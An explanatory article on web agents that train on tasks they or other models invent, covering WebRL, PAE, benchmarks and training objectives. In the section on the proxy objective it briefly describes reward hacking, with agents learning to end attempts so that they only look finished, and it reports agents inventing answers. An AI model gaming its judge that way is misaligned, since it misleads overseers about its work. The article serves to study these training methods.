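# Web agents that set their own tasks and train on the results

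## What is a web agent that sets its own tasks?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. It reads a web page, chooses an action such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, reads the resulting page, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Developers have mostly trained web agents on tasks and demonstrations that people supplied. A web agent that sets its own tasks learns in a loop instead. A model generates tasks for a website, the agent attempts them, and a model judges the attempts. Training then adjusts the agent's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) to make the successful behaviour more likely, and the next round starts with the adjusted agent.

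The loop is attractive because it needs very little human labour. That also makes it risky, because nobody checks whether the invented tasks are worth learning or whether the agent completed them.

### Pages, actions and rewards

The model can receive a page as text, an image or both. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website that researchers can run on their own machines. The experimenter chooses whether the agent gets the raw HTML, a screenshot or the accessibility tree, a trimmed version of the HTML that lists each element's role, text and properties. Elements are numbered, so if "Add to Cart" is number 1582, the agent can click 1582 without working out where the button is on the screen. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to screenshots. A script draws a numbered border around most of the links, buttons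 and text boxes, and the model picks an element by its number. The WebVoyager agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision, completed 59.1% of its test tasks with these screenshots and 40.1% with only the accessibility tree. The two versions did about equally well on text-heavy sites such as GitHub.

Web agents choose from a short list of actions. The WebVoyager agent can click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or give a final answer, which ends the attempt. WebArena adds hovering, key combinations and moving between tabs. In long attempts, screenshots can fill up the limited input that a model can process at once. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenWebRL* that the screenshots from 30 steps can exceed the limit of even a model that accepts 64,000 tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in image data). Their agent keeps only the current screenshot, plus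 a written record of its earlier reasoning and of what each action changed on the page.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on up to the final answer, where o is what the agent observed at a step and a is what it did. The model being trained is the policy, written π, which gives each possible next action a probability based on the task and the trajectory so far. The agent never observes the full state of the site, because information such as a shop's stock records or a user's order history is stored in a database behind the page.

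When the attempt ends, the trajectory receives a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yang and colleagues also give a negative reward when repeated malformed commands end an attempt early. A single reward for the whole attempt gives little information about individual actions, so a 0 after fifteen actions doesn't show which one was the mistake.

### Why people cannot write enough tasks

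WebArena has 812 tasks, made by filling in 241 templates. Each task needs its own test of success. For a factual question, two annotators wrote down the right answer, and a third settled disagreements. For a task that changes something on the site, such as posting to a forum, three authors wrote small programs that find the relevant record, sometimes by querying the site's database, and compare it with what the task required. Such a test is a ground-truth check, meaning that it does not rely on a model to judge the attempt. For some free-form answers, however, WebArena uses GPT-4 to compare the answer with the reference. Training tasks took similar effort. For *VisualAgentBench*, a set of agent tests from 2024, five authors wrote about 40 task prototypes with matching solver programs to obtain 1,186 training examples for WebArena's sites.

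On the live web, researchers can't access a site's database, and the correct answers can change. Only 22.3% of the 643 tasks in He and colleagues' collection had a stable answer that could be written down. The others were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or concerned changing information such as flight prices. Tasks can also stop working. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. People could in principle judge each result instead of relying on fixed answers, but a typical training run in Yang and colleagues' experiments needed 43,200 verdicts.

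Four benchmarks recur in research on these agents:

- WebArena's 812 tasks run on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other sites, and computer science students completed 78% of a sample.
- WebArena-Lite, which *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced, keeps 165 of those tasks, repairs the success checks of 30 and drops tasks that span several sites.
- WebVoyager consists of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, most of which GPT-4 drafted and people then verified, with a human or a model judging each attempt as a whole.
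- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites and likewise depends on human or model judgement.

Of the two live benchmarks, WebVoyager is a good deal easier than Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues tested a crude agent that runs one Google search and opens a result. It solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample and 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample.

### The loop, and what it substitutes

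In a self-training loop, models do the work that people would otherwise do. A proposer writes practice tasks from some information about a site. The policy attempts each task, often several times. A judge, typically a model that can read screenshots, scores each trajectory 1 or 0, and a training step updates the policy. One pass through these steps is called a round. The phrase "sets its own tasks" is a little loose, because the proposer and the judge are often separate models from the agent.

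Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, spell out what the arrangement assumes. Let C be the distribution of tasks that real users would ask for, and R the reward that records whether the agent satisfied them. Training has access to neither. It works with a proxy task distribution Ĉ, which the proposer supplies, and a proxy reward R̂, which the judge supplies:

What matters: J(θ) = E[R(τ, g)], with the task g drawn from C

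What training raises: Ĵ(θ) = E[R̂(τ, g)], with the task g drawn from Ĉ

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, τ for the trajectory the policy produces on task g, and E for the average. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem in nearly the same way for agents that call software tools, but tests them on tool-use benchmarks, not websites.

These definitions don't guarantee that raising Ĵ raises J. If the proposer writes a hundred product searches and never a return or a complaint, the agent can improve at errands that make up a small part of what users want. If the judge misses some kinds of failure, the agent can learn to end its attempts in ways that only look finished. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The reason to try anyway is that thinking of a plausible errand and recognising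 a correctly filled shopping cart both seem easier for current models than filling the cart.

In an invented example of one round, the proposer receives the name of an online shop and a few screenshots, and writes the task "Put the cheapest electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres in the cart." The policy makes eight attempts. In one, the agent searches for kettles, filters by capacity, sorts by price and adds the first result. In another, it forgets to sort and adds a 1.7-litre kettle at twice the price of the cheapest. The other six fail visibly, because the agent adds a kettle that is too small or scrolls until it hits the step limit. The judge reads the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots. It passes both the correct attempt and the unsorted one, because each ends with one large kettle in the cart. The training step therefore receives two rewards of 1, one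 of them mistaken, and six of 0.

### Two ways to train on the outcome

Rejection fine-tuning, also known as filtered behaviour cloning, discards the six failures and trains the policy to imitate the two trajectories that passed. In symbols, it adjusts the weights to increase

Σᵢ rᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, aᵢₜ is the action at step t, and hᵢₜ is everything the agent had to go on at that point. Since rᵢ is 0 for a failure, failed attempts drop out of the sum. The policy learns what to copy and gets no direct signal about what to avoid. The method is simple and stable enough to suit a set-up with thousands of browsers running at once, which is partly why PAE uses it.

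GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, makes use of the failures as well. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. With n attempts and rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the actions in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. In the kettle example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passed attempt gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The mistaken pass gets exactly the same push as the real success.

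When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the attempts passes, the formula gives each pass a score of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure a score of −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare success therefore scores higher than a common one. If six of the eight attempts had passed, each pass would have scored only 0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the task provides no training signal. The policy therefore learns nothing from a round in which the proposer writes only trivial or impossible tasks.

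In the web version that Yang and colleagues describe, the advantage of a trajectory applies to every token the agent produced in it, across all its steps. Training therefore makes a sensible click in a failed attempt less likely, along with the mistake. The method relies on averaging over many attempts to separate good actions from bad ones.

GRPO also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its old value in one update. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from an earlier reference policy. The multi-round version in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits drift within an iteration but not over many. Yang and colleagues' objective for web agents keeps the clipping but has no KL term.

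The evidence on how much the training method matters is clearer in mathematics than on the web. In experiments with a small model on maths problems, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO beat rejection fine-tuning. It also found that rejection fine-tuning worked better on fresh attempts from the current policy than on attempts from the starting model. That gap appeared late in training, once the current policy had become quite different from the starting model. On the web, there is good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward given only at the end of each attempt. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) combined a warm-up on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on 0/1 rewards and raised Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 8.5% to 44.8% on WebArena-Lite. But those rewards came from rule-based checks, which a loop that sets and marks its own tasks doesn't have.

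### Agents that change only their notes

Other agents also improve with practice, but their weights stay fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates improvements to the model itself from improvements to the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory and tools. It describes improving the model as slower and more lasting, and improving the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts both as self-evolving, so a paper that uses the term may be about either.

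The two can look almost identical from the outside. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes tasks for a website, attempts them and judges the results, as in the loop above. A success then becomes a short Python program, such as one that fills in a drug site's pill identification form, and the program joins a library that the agent can use later. The underlying model, GPT-4o, does not change. The library raised the success rate on WebArena by a relative 31.8%, and a weaker model could use it too. *ReasoningBank* (2025) stores written strategies from past attempts and looks up the relevant ones when a new task arrives.

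Zheng and colleagues give catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data, as one reason not to update the weights. A developer can delete a faulty program from a library but has no comparable way to remove one bad lesson from a model's weights, so errors in the tasks or the judging matter more when training changes the weights. The distinction between building a library and training the weights is blurring somewhat. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a skill-library system for visual web agents, cites SkillRL as a close predecessor, and SkillRL trains an agent with GRPO while building a skill library.

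### Where the idea came from

Machines that invent their own problems predate language models. *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a system that searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem solver, and accepts the pair only if the changed solver provably solves the new task and every earlier one. Current web agents that set their own tasks have no such guarantee.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin et al., 2017) splits one agent into two roles in simple simulated worlds. "Alice" performs some actions, and "Bob" must then undo or repeat them. If they take times t_A and t_B, Alice's reward is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A) and Bob's is −γ·t_B, where γ is a scaling constant. Alice does best by finding the simplest task Bob cannot yet do, which produces a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as Bob improves. Alice cannot set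 an impossible task because she has to carry out each one herself, whereas a language model that writes tasks as text can. The method also needs a world that the agent can reverse or reset, but an order on a live shopping site is hard to undo.

Work on unsupervised skill discovery dropped tasks altogether. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) rewarded simulated robots for behaving in ways that an observer program could tell apart. The robots learned to run, hop and do backflips without anyone specifying these behaviours. The researchers also identified a failure in an earlier method that learned how often to practise each skill. It practised its more diverse skills most, the others stopped improving, and soon it was practising only a handful. They avoided this by setting the practice frequencies in advance.

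The other ancestor, self-generated instructions, came from language modelling. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write new tasks starting from 175 hand-written ones, discarded any worded too much like an existing task, and trained GPT-3 on the roughly 52,000 instructions that remained. The trained model followed instructions far better, even though an author who checked 200 of the examples found only 54% of them correct in every part. The procedure had no external check on whether an answer was right. In 2024, WebRL and PAE combined the two lines of work by having a language model write tasks and an agent attempt them on websites, where its attempts could fail.

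## How does a complete training loop work?

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains every stage of such a loop in one system. It trains open models to operate WebArena's copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a content management system (CMS), which a shop's staff use to handle orders and reports. A full run has eight rounds, and each adds 500 tasks written by a model.

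The loop also uses two models besides the policy and the judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the tasks and filters out impossible ones. A critic estimates how likely the policy is to complete a task, at the start or partway through.

### Before the first round

Llama-3.1-8B completes only 4.8% of the test tasks before fine-tuning, so a loop that started from it would have hardly any successes to learn from. Qi and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model to imitate demonstrations from the 1,186 training examples in *VisualAgentBench*. Each example has an instruction, a successful trajectory and a reward function (a program that checks the result). They describe the demonstrations as human-labelled, though solver programs produced them.

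The fine-tuned model then attempts the same instructions itself, and the reward functions score its attempts. The instructions it fails go into a failure set, which later supplies the proposer with examples. The demonstrations go into a replay buffer, a store of successful trajectories for reuse.

The judge needs training in advance too, because a newly invented task has no reward function. Qi and colleagues reworded the training instructions, changed details such as place and product names, and adapted the hand-written reward functions to match. Several agents attempted these tasks, and the reward functions labelled the attempts. These attempts and the original examples made up 12,200 labelled trajectories. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from them to predict the label, so that it could judge tasks without a reward function.

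### One round, step by step

The round starts with GPT-4o, which receives tasks that the policy has failed and writes new ones for the same site. It is prompted to make the new tasks more varied but similarly difficult, and to reuse the names of places, users and products where possible, since an invented product would not be in the shop. The new tasks tend to get harder even so, probably because the examples are ones that the improving agent still fails.

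In one early task, the agent had to find the order quantity in a report on best-selling products in October 2022 with the ambiguous instruction "for the year". A later variant specified a yearly interval for the report. The agent completed this clearer version, and Qi and colleagues report that doing so helped it complete the vague one too. Other new tasks were harder, such as comparing the largest pending order with the largest completed one.

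The critic screens the new tasks for difficulty. It scores each task from 0 to 1 based on the instruction and the site's starting page. Only tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75 stay in, which removes those that look too easy or nearly hopeless. This screening may do very little in the first round, because the published algorithm starts the critic with a random output layer and lists no training for it before the first batch of tasks arrives.

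A second filter removes tasks that the sites cannot support. Qi and colleagues read through generated tasks and wrote rules to exclude the impossible ones. GPT-4o applies these rules to every new task, so people do not have to inspect each batch. The rules exclude tasks that need weather or live traffic on the map, refunds in the CMS, or order tracking in the shop. They list no exclusions for the forum and the code-hosting site, so GPT-4o has to rely on its general knowledge of Reddit and GitLab. An impossible task that passes the filter wastes an attempt and, worse, any success that the judge reports on it must be a mistake.

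Once 500 tasks have passed both filters, the policy attempts them. It works from text alone: the instruction, its earlier actions and a simplified version of the page's HTML with numbered elements. At each step it writes one command and a comment describing the element it is using. It can also copy a fact from the page into a note.

The judge then receives the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of only the final page, because earlier pages would not fit into its input. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the judge assigns a higher probability to the word YES than to the word NO, and 0 otherwise.

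Training updates both the policy and the critic, using all the new attempts, including failures, and a selection of old successes from the buffer. The new successes then join the buffer, the newly failed tasks join the failure set, and the next round begins.

All of this depends on the judge, which is right about four times in five. Its verdicts matched the reward functions on 80.8% of WebArena-Lite test attempts and matched human labels on 79.4% of a sample of 100. Three judges built on GPT-4 scored between 70.5% and 73.3%, but the comparison favours the trained judge, because it was trained on thousands of labelled attempts on the same sites while the GPT-4 judges had only a prompt. If 150 of 500 attempts really succeed, and the judge is wrong about one in five successes and one in five failures, it passes 120 real successes and 70 failures. More than a third of the "successes" entering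 the buffer are then false, and later rounds can train on them again.

### Deriving the update

The update has a simple aim: to earn reward without moving far from the policy of the previous round, which serves as the reference, π_ref. Write s for what the policy has in front of it at a step (the instruction, the page and its earlier actions) and a for the action it takes. Training should maximise

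E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ]

Averaged over the policy's own actions, the log term is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far apart they are. The objective therefore constrains this divergence, and β sets how strongly it penalizes moving away. A shift in probability is worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty.

Now take a single page. Let V\*(s) be the highest total that any policy can reach from s onwards, with the penalties included. Action a brings reward r and leads to the next situation s′, so before its own penalty it is worth r + V\*(s′). The policy has to divide its probability among the possible actions so that their average worth, minus the penalty, is as large as possible. Qi and colleagues take the solution from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, following *From r to Q* (2024), which treats each token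 that a language model writes as an action. The best policy multiplies every old probability by an exponential factor:

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)) / β )

Subtracting V\*(s) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The expression r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s) is the advantage of the action, A\*(s, a), which measures how much better the action is than what the policy could expect from that page anyway. Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

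β log( π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = A\*(s, a)

The best policy satisfies this equation for every action. Training can therefore measure how far the current policy is from satisfying it, and reduce the squared gap:

L = E[ ( β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − A(s, a) )² ]

The derivation assumes that an action determines the next state. This is exactly true when the action is generating a token, since the next state is the old text plus that token. It is a fair approximation on self-hosted sites that reset to the same state, and a poorer one on live sites with pop-ups and shifting search results.

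In the loss, A has lost its star because nobody knows the true advantage. The critic supplies an estimate:

A = ½ ( rₜ + V(s′) − V(s) ) + ½ ( r_T − V(s) )

Here V is the critic's estimated chance of success, rₜ is the reward at this step (0 until the last one) and r_T is the judge's final verdict. The first half of the formula credits the action for improving the agent's prospects, and the second half credits it for how the attempt ended. Suppose that opening the best-sellers report raises the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. If the attempt succeeds, the click gets ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.4. If a later mistake makes the attempt fail, the click gets ½ × 0.3 − ½ × 0.5 = −0.1. GRPO would penalize this click as heavily as the mistake, so a decent critic helps on long tasks, although it adds another model that can be wrong. V is also not exactly the V\* of the derivation, but Qi and colleagues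 argue that updates based on the estimate can still improve the policy.

### What β does

The loss for an action reaches zero when π/π_ref = exp(A/β). With A = 0.4 and β = 1, the target ratio is about 1.5, so an action that had a probability of 20% should rise to about 30%. With β = 0.1, the same advantage gives a ratio of about 55. An action that started above roughly 1.8% can't reach that target because its probability can't exceed 1, so training keeps pushing its probability towards 1. A small β thus lets a single noisy advantage estimate of 0.4 override nearly everything the policy had learned before.

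The direction of each update makes the restraint visible. For a given action it is proportional to

( A − β log(π/π_ref) ) ∇ log π

where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. In the 20% example with β = 1, the bracket starts at 0.4. It has shrunk to 0.18 by the time the action's probability reaches 25%, and it vanishes at about 30%. Beyond that point it is negative and pushes the probability back down. REINFORCE, a simpler and older method, has only A in the bracket, so its push never fades as the probability rises. The formula works in the other direction for bad actions: an advantage of −0.4 sets a target of about two thirds of the old probability.

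Qi and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 10 in a single round. The smallest value performed badly, which they attributed to overfitting on the latest data. Without the replay buffer, large values also hurt performance because the policy could barely change. With the buffer, performance stayed high even at large β.

The reference policy is updated every round, as in multi-round GRPO, so drift can still add up over a run. At β = 1, a rare action with an advantage of 0.4 in all eight rounds could become about 25 times as likely as it was at the start.

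### Reusing old successes

The replay buffer is the second defence against catastrophic forgetting. Old data is easy to use because the loss needs only a situation, an action and an estimated advantage, and the action doesn't have to come from the current policy.

The buffer holds only successful trajectories. At the start of each round, WebRL uses the previous round's policy to compute the perplexity of every stored action. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the action's tokens. WebRL reuses actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which corresponds to a mean token probability between 0.5 and 0.95. The probability of generating a whole action is lower, at 36% for a 20-token action with a mean of 0.95. Old data can make up at most two thirds of a round's training set.

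The selection rule leaves out actions that the policy has already mastered and actions that it finds very unlikely. Qi and colleagues compared four rules in the first round:

| Old actions reused | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 29.1% |
| Very familiar only (perplexity below 1/0.95) | 27.9% |
| Middle band | 31.5% |
| Unfamiliar only (perplexity above 1/0.5) | 23.0% |

On a test of 165 tasks, the agent trained on the middle band solved four more than the agent trained on everything, which is well within sampling error. The result for unfamiliar actions is more convincing, since the agent trained only on those solved 14 fewer tasks than the one trained on the middle band.

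Qi and colleagues also tried keeping failed trajectories in the buffer, but this made progress slower and more erratic. Their explanation is that the correct actions in failed attempts receive negative advantages along with the mistakes.

Old data may lack situations that the current agent needs to learn to handle. *WebAgent-R1*, which trains only on attempts by the current policy, gives the example of an agent that must log out of an account and then edit the user's profile. If all the training data comes from an earlier version of the agent that never logged out, the agent has no chance to learn that it must log in again. This is a serious objection to training on old data alone, but a weaker one to WebRL, which collects fresh attempts in every round.

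### Results on the 165 test tasks

WebRL roughly doubled the success rate that imitation had achieved, for all three models that Qi and colleagues trained:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% and GPT-4o 13.9% with a simple prompt and no training. The abstract of *WebRL* on the conference's website gives 47.3% for the 70B model, which amounts to three fewer completed tasks than the paper reports. *WebAgent-R1* reports a higher starting score for Llama-3.1-8B because it uses the better of its own measurement and the published one.

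The gains varied a lot by site. The 8B model went from 6.7% after imitation to 46.7% on the code-hosting site, and from 20.0% to 54.3% on the CMS. On the map it improved only from 33.3% to 36.7%, after rising and then falling back during the run. Qi and colleagues suspect that the agent's progress on the shop and the CMS hurt its performance on the map.

The imitation-trained model often got stuck repeating one action, especially scrolling down through tables in the CMS. WebRL made such loops much rarer and taught the agent to change an approach that wasn't working. For example, when a search for a pharmacy within 20 minutes' walk of Carnegie Mellon University returned nothing useful, the agent searched for a pharmacy near the university instead. On tasks of ten steps or more, the trained agent still clearly outperformed agents produced by other methods.

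These scores are now out of date as measures of ability. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 165 tasks. In its best set-up, it passed the automatic checks on 51 of them, or 30.9%. Human reviewers found another 12 successes that the checks had missed, often because the right answer was in the wrong format, which brought the total to 38.2%. WebRL's 8B agent from 2024 scored higher, probably because it had learned the routes through these five sites, and the kinds of answer their checks accept, from demonstrations and a judge that came from the same source. Like the imitation-trained models, GPT-5.5 sometimes scrolled up and down pointlessly, and this was the main cause of 32 of its 102 remaining failures. Small models also start from a higher baseline now. In the same audit, Qwen3.5 9B passed 13.9% of the tasks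 without being trained on them, nearly three times what Llama-3.1-8B managed before any training.

### Taking parts away

To find out which components matter, Qi and colleagues removed them and reran the loop with the 8B model. Without the replay buffer, performance declined over successive rounds. With neither the buffer nor the KL constraint, it fell quickly and after eight rounds was 20.0%, slightly below the 20.6% the model started with. With the buffer but not the constraint, the agent improved, but less than with both.

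The pattern fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that a policy trained only on each round's new tasks overfits to them and forgets what it knew. The KL constraint slows the forgetting, but in these runs it did not prevent it without old data to train on. This is direct evidence from web tasks that forgetting can cancel the gains from self-training in as few as eight rounds.

The full WebRL system seems fairly robust to changes in the random seed and in the wording of the proposer's prompt. In four runs with different seeds, its success rate fluctuated but rose overall, and it finished ahead of every other method. With three versions of the proposer's prompt, its final scores were 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%.

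### Does the curriculum deserve the credit?

Qi and colleagues attribute much of WebRL's success to its curriculum. Their most prominent evidence is a comparison with DigiRL, which practises on a fixed set of tasks and reached 30.3% with the same 8B model. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed DigiRL for operating Android phones, where it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 17.7% to 67.2% on everyday search and shopping tasks. For the comparison, Qi and colleagues adapted it to WebArena and ran it for eight rounds on the tasks from WebRL's first round.

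The twelve-point gap does not isolate the effect of the curriculum, because DigiRL also updates the policy differently. It estimates the advantage of each action, keeps the actions above a threshold and trains the policy to imitate them. It has no term that directly lowers the probability of bad actions or keeps the policy close to the previous round's. DigiRL, as Bai and colleagues designed it, also has its own curriculum, in which a second value model ranks the tasks in the fixed set by how much the agent stands to learn from them.

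An early version of the WebRL paper had no better test of the curriculum than this comparison, with DigiRL as the example of training without it. The ICLR version adds the two missing combinations. With WebRL's update on the first round's tasks alone, the agent finished at around 33 to 35%, only slightly ahead of DigiRL. With DigiRL's update on the evolving tasks, it did much better than ordinary DigiRL but stayed behind WebRL. New tasks therefore helped under both updates, adding roughly eight to ten points for WebRL. These results support the curriculum much more strongly than the original comparison did.

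This comparison doesn't show why the new tasks help. The fixed-task agent practised on the same 500 tasks for eight rounds, while the full system worked through 4,000 different ones. The extra points could come from building on failures and matching difficulty to ability, or just from variety. A run with 4,000 tasks written in advance, without regard to the agent's failures, would distinguish these explanations, but Qi and colleagues don't report one. Other systems set difficulty in other ways, such as by measuring success rates or rewarding the task proposer.

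Some of the other comparisons are more biased in WebRL's favor. Rejection fine-tuning scored 23.0% with the 8B model. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates every action but gives better ones more weight, scored 28.5%. Both trained only on data from WebRL's first round, whereas WebRL scored 42.4% after eight rounds. A fairer comparison uses WebRL's score after one round, 31.5%, which is five tasks ahead of advantage-weighted regression.

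Later work showed that a fixed set of tasks can do as well when the rewards are reliable. *WebAgent-R1* trained the same 8B model on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, using a version of GRPO with rule-based rewards. It scored 44.8%, four tasks better than WebRL, which is no real difference. Those 647 tasks were probably very good preparation, since they come from the same set of templates as the test. WebRL's loop therefore matched a large set of human-written tasks with human-written checks, using tasks from GPT-4o and a judge that was wrong a fifth of the time. WebRL's result is more useful for a website that has no such human-written set.

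### What people still supply

WebRL automates the loop's repeated work, but people had to prepare a lot before it could run. They wrote the solver programs behind the 1,186 demonstrations, whose instructions also became the proposer's first examples. The judge was trained using hand-written reward functions, which Qi and colleagues had to adapt whenever they changed a task's details. They also reviewed generated tasks by hand to compile the rules on impossible ones. This work was specific to five websites, and moving the loop to a sixth would mean repeating much of it.

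Later systems have simplified some of these parts. Yang and colleagues still begin with imitation, because small general-purpose models know too little about operating websites, but their demonstrations come from a stronger open model. *WebGym* (2026) simplifies the update by training Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads screenshots, to imitate its own successful attempts as they come in, without a loss like WebRL's. This raised the model's score from 26.2% to 42.9% on WebGym's own test tasks, which are not comparable with WebArena's.

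WebRL also relies on GPT-4o, a model outside the loop, to write every new task and screen it for feasibility. GPT-4o itself completed only 13.9% of the test tasks, fewer than the 8B agent completed before the first round.

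## Can an agent learn from models that browse worse than it does?

GPT-4o's role in WebRL suggests that a model can write useful practice tasks for an agent that already browses better than it does. Zhou and colleagues based Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE) on a broader idea. They argue that current models are better at proposing tasks, and at recognising completed ones, than at carrying them out. If they are right, one model could both set the tasks and judge the results for an agent that outperforms it.

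Language model researchers call the second half of this claim, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, the generation-verification gap. It does not always hold. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which examines the gap for factual knowledge, cites work showing that the assumption is fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and cases where models seem to produce answers better than they check them. Finding out whether the gap exists for browsing therefore requires tests on browsing tasks.

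### The proposer, the judge and the agent

In PAE's default setup, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, is both proposer and judge. For a well-known site, the proposer receives only the site's name. It is shown one sample task, about the price and specifications of Apple's Mac Studio, and told to write 25 tasks that a typical user of the named site might want done. Each task should take at least three to seven steps, need no login and not depend on the current time or the user's location. The last three screenshots and the agent's answer should also be enough to judge whether the agent succeeded. This rule makes the judge's work easier, but it discourages tasks whose evidence is spread over many pages, such as comparing the cancellation terms of six hotels.

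The names of WebArena's self-hosted sites are less informative. For the map, Zhou and colleagues wrote three sample tasks by hand to set the difficulty. For the forum and the shop, they asked for very basic tasks that change nothing on the site. They also tried showing the proposer screenshots. To collect these, they carried out ten representative tasks on each site themselves and kept the ten most distinctive pages.

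The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, then marks the attempt as a success or failure. Its prompt includes a warning that the agent is quite likely to make up an answer. The judge should fail any attempt whose claims the screenshots don't support, and any attempt that finds something merely similar to what the task requires.

The agent is LLaVA-1.6, an open model that takes images as input, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. It is given a screenshot with numbered elements and has ten steps to finish a task. It writes out its reasoning before each action, and it is trained on both.

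PAE trains the agent by rejection fine-tuning. In each round on the WebVoyager sites, the agent makes 4,096 attempts at tasks drawn from the proposer's pool. PAE is much simpler than WebRL because it has no critic, KL constraint or task filter.

### What self-training added

LLaVA could not have started this loop unaided, because its 7B version completed 0% of the WebVoyager tasks and its 34B version 0.9%. Claude 3 Sonnet first made 11,220 attempts at generated tasks on 85 other websites, and LLaVA learned to imitate all of them, although only 25% were successful by Claude's own judgement. For WebArena, the 7B agent then imitated another 3,000 attempts on each of three sites, because habits from commercial websites didn't transfer well. Most commercial map sites can handle a search such as "pittsburgh to new york", but WebArena's map returns no results for it.

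PAE then improved on this imitation-trained start in every test:

| Test | Agent | After imitation | After PAE | Claude 3 Sonnet as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 13 sites | 7B | 14.9% | 22.3% | 42.4% |
| WebVoyager, 13 sites | 34B | 22.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% |
| 85 sites not used in self-training | 7B | 9.1% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| 85 sites not used in self-training | 34B | 16.1% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
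| WebArena Easy | 7B | 18.0% | 24.6% | 36.0% |

After PAE, the 7B agent did as well on WebVoyager as the 34B agent trained only by imitation. PAE improved the 7B agent's scores on 10 of the 13 sites and the 34B agent's on 12, but the 7B agent fell from 5.1% to zero on the sports site ESPN. All these scores are low by current standards. Yang and colleagues measured 52.6% on a slightly different version of WebVoyager for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open model, before they trained it.

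WebArena Easy needs some explanation. It consists of 108 original WebArena tasks on the map, plus 50 simplified tasks each for the forum and the shop. On the original forum and shop tasks, the imitation-trained agent scored only 1.4% and 5.8%. About half of those successes were lucky guesses of "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote easier ones, such as opening the shop's patio and garden category. Much of PAE's gain came from the simplified shop tasks, where the score rose from 25.4% to 42.3%, or about eight tasks. On the unaltered map tasks it rose from 15.2% to 19.5%, which is four or five tasks out of 108. (The paper's text gives a gain of 10.8 points on WebArena Easy, but the scores in its results table differ by 6.6.)

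The two agents improved in different ways. After imitation, the 7B agent often invented answers. In one attempt it quoted a detailed trade-in value for an iPhone 13 Pro Max without having opened any page about trade-ins. Human annotators found that PAE reduced the rate of invented answers from 37% to 23%, possibly because the agent's judge had instructions to look for them. The 34B agent more often had a sensible plan but couldn't carry it out, for instance because it didn't know which button to click. The rate of these errors fell from 45% to 21%.

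The written reasoning mattered mainly for tasks the proposer had not created. Without it, the agent still improved on the proposed tasks but did much worse on the WebArena Easy test. Ĵ, the score that training raises, went up with much less benefit to J, the score that matters.

### A weaker teacher

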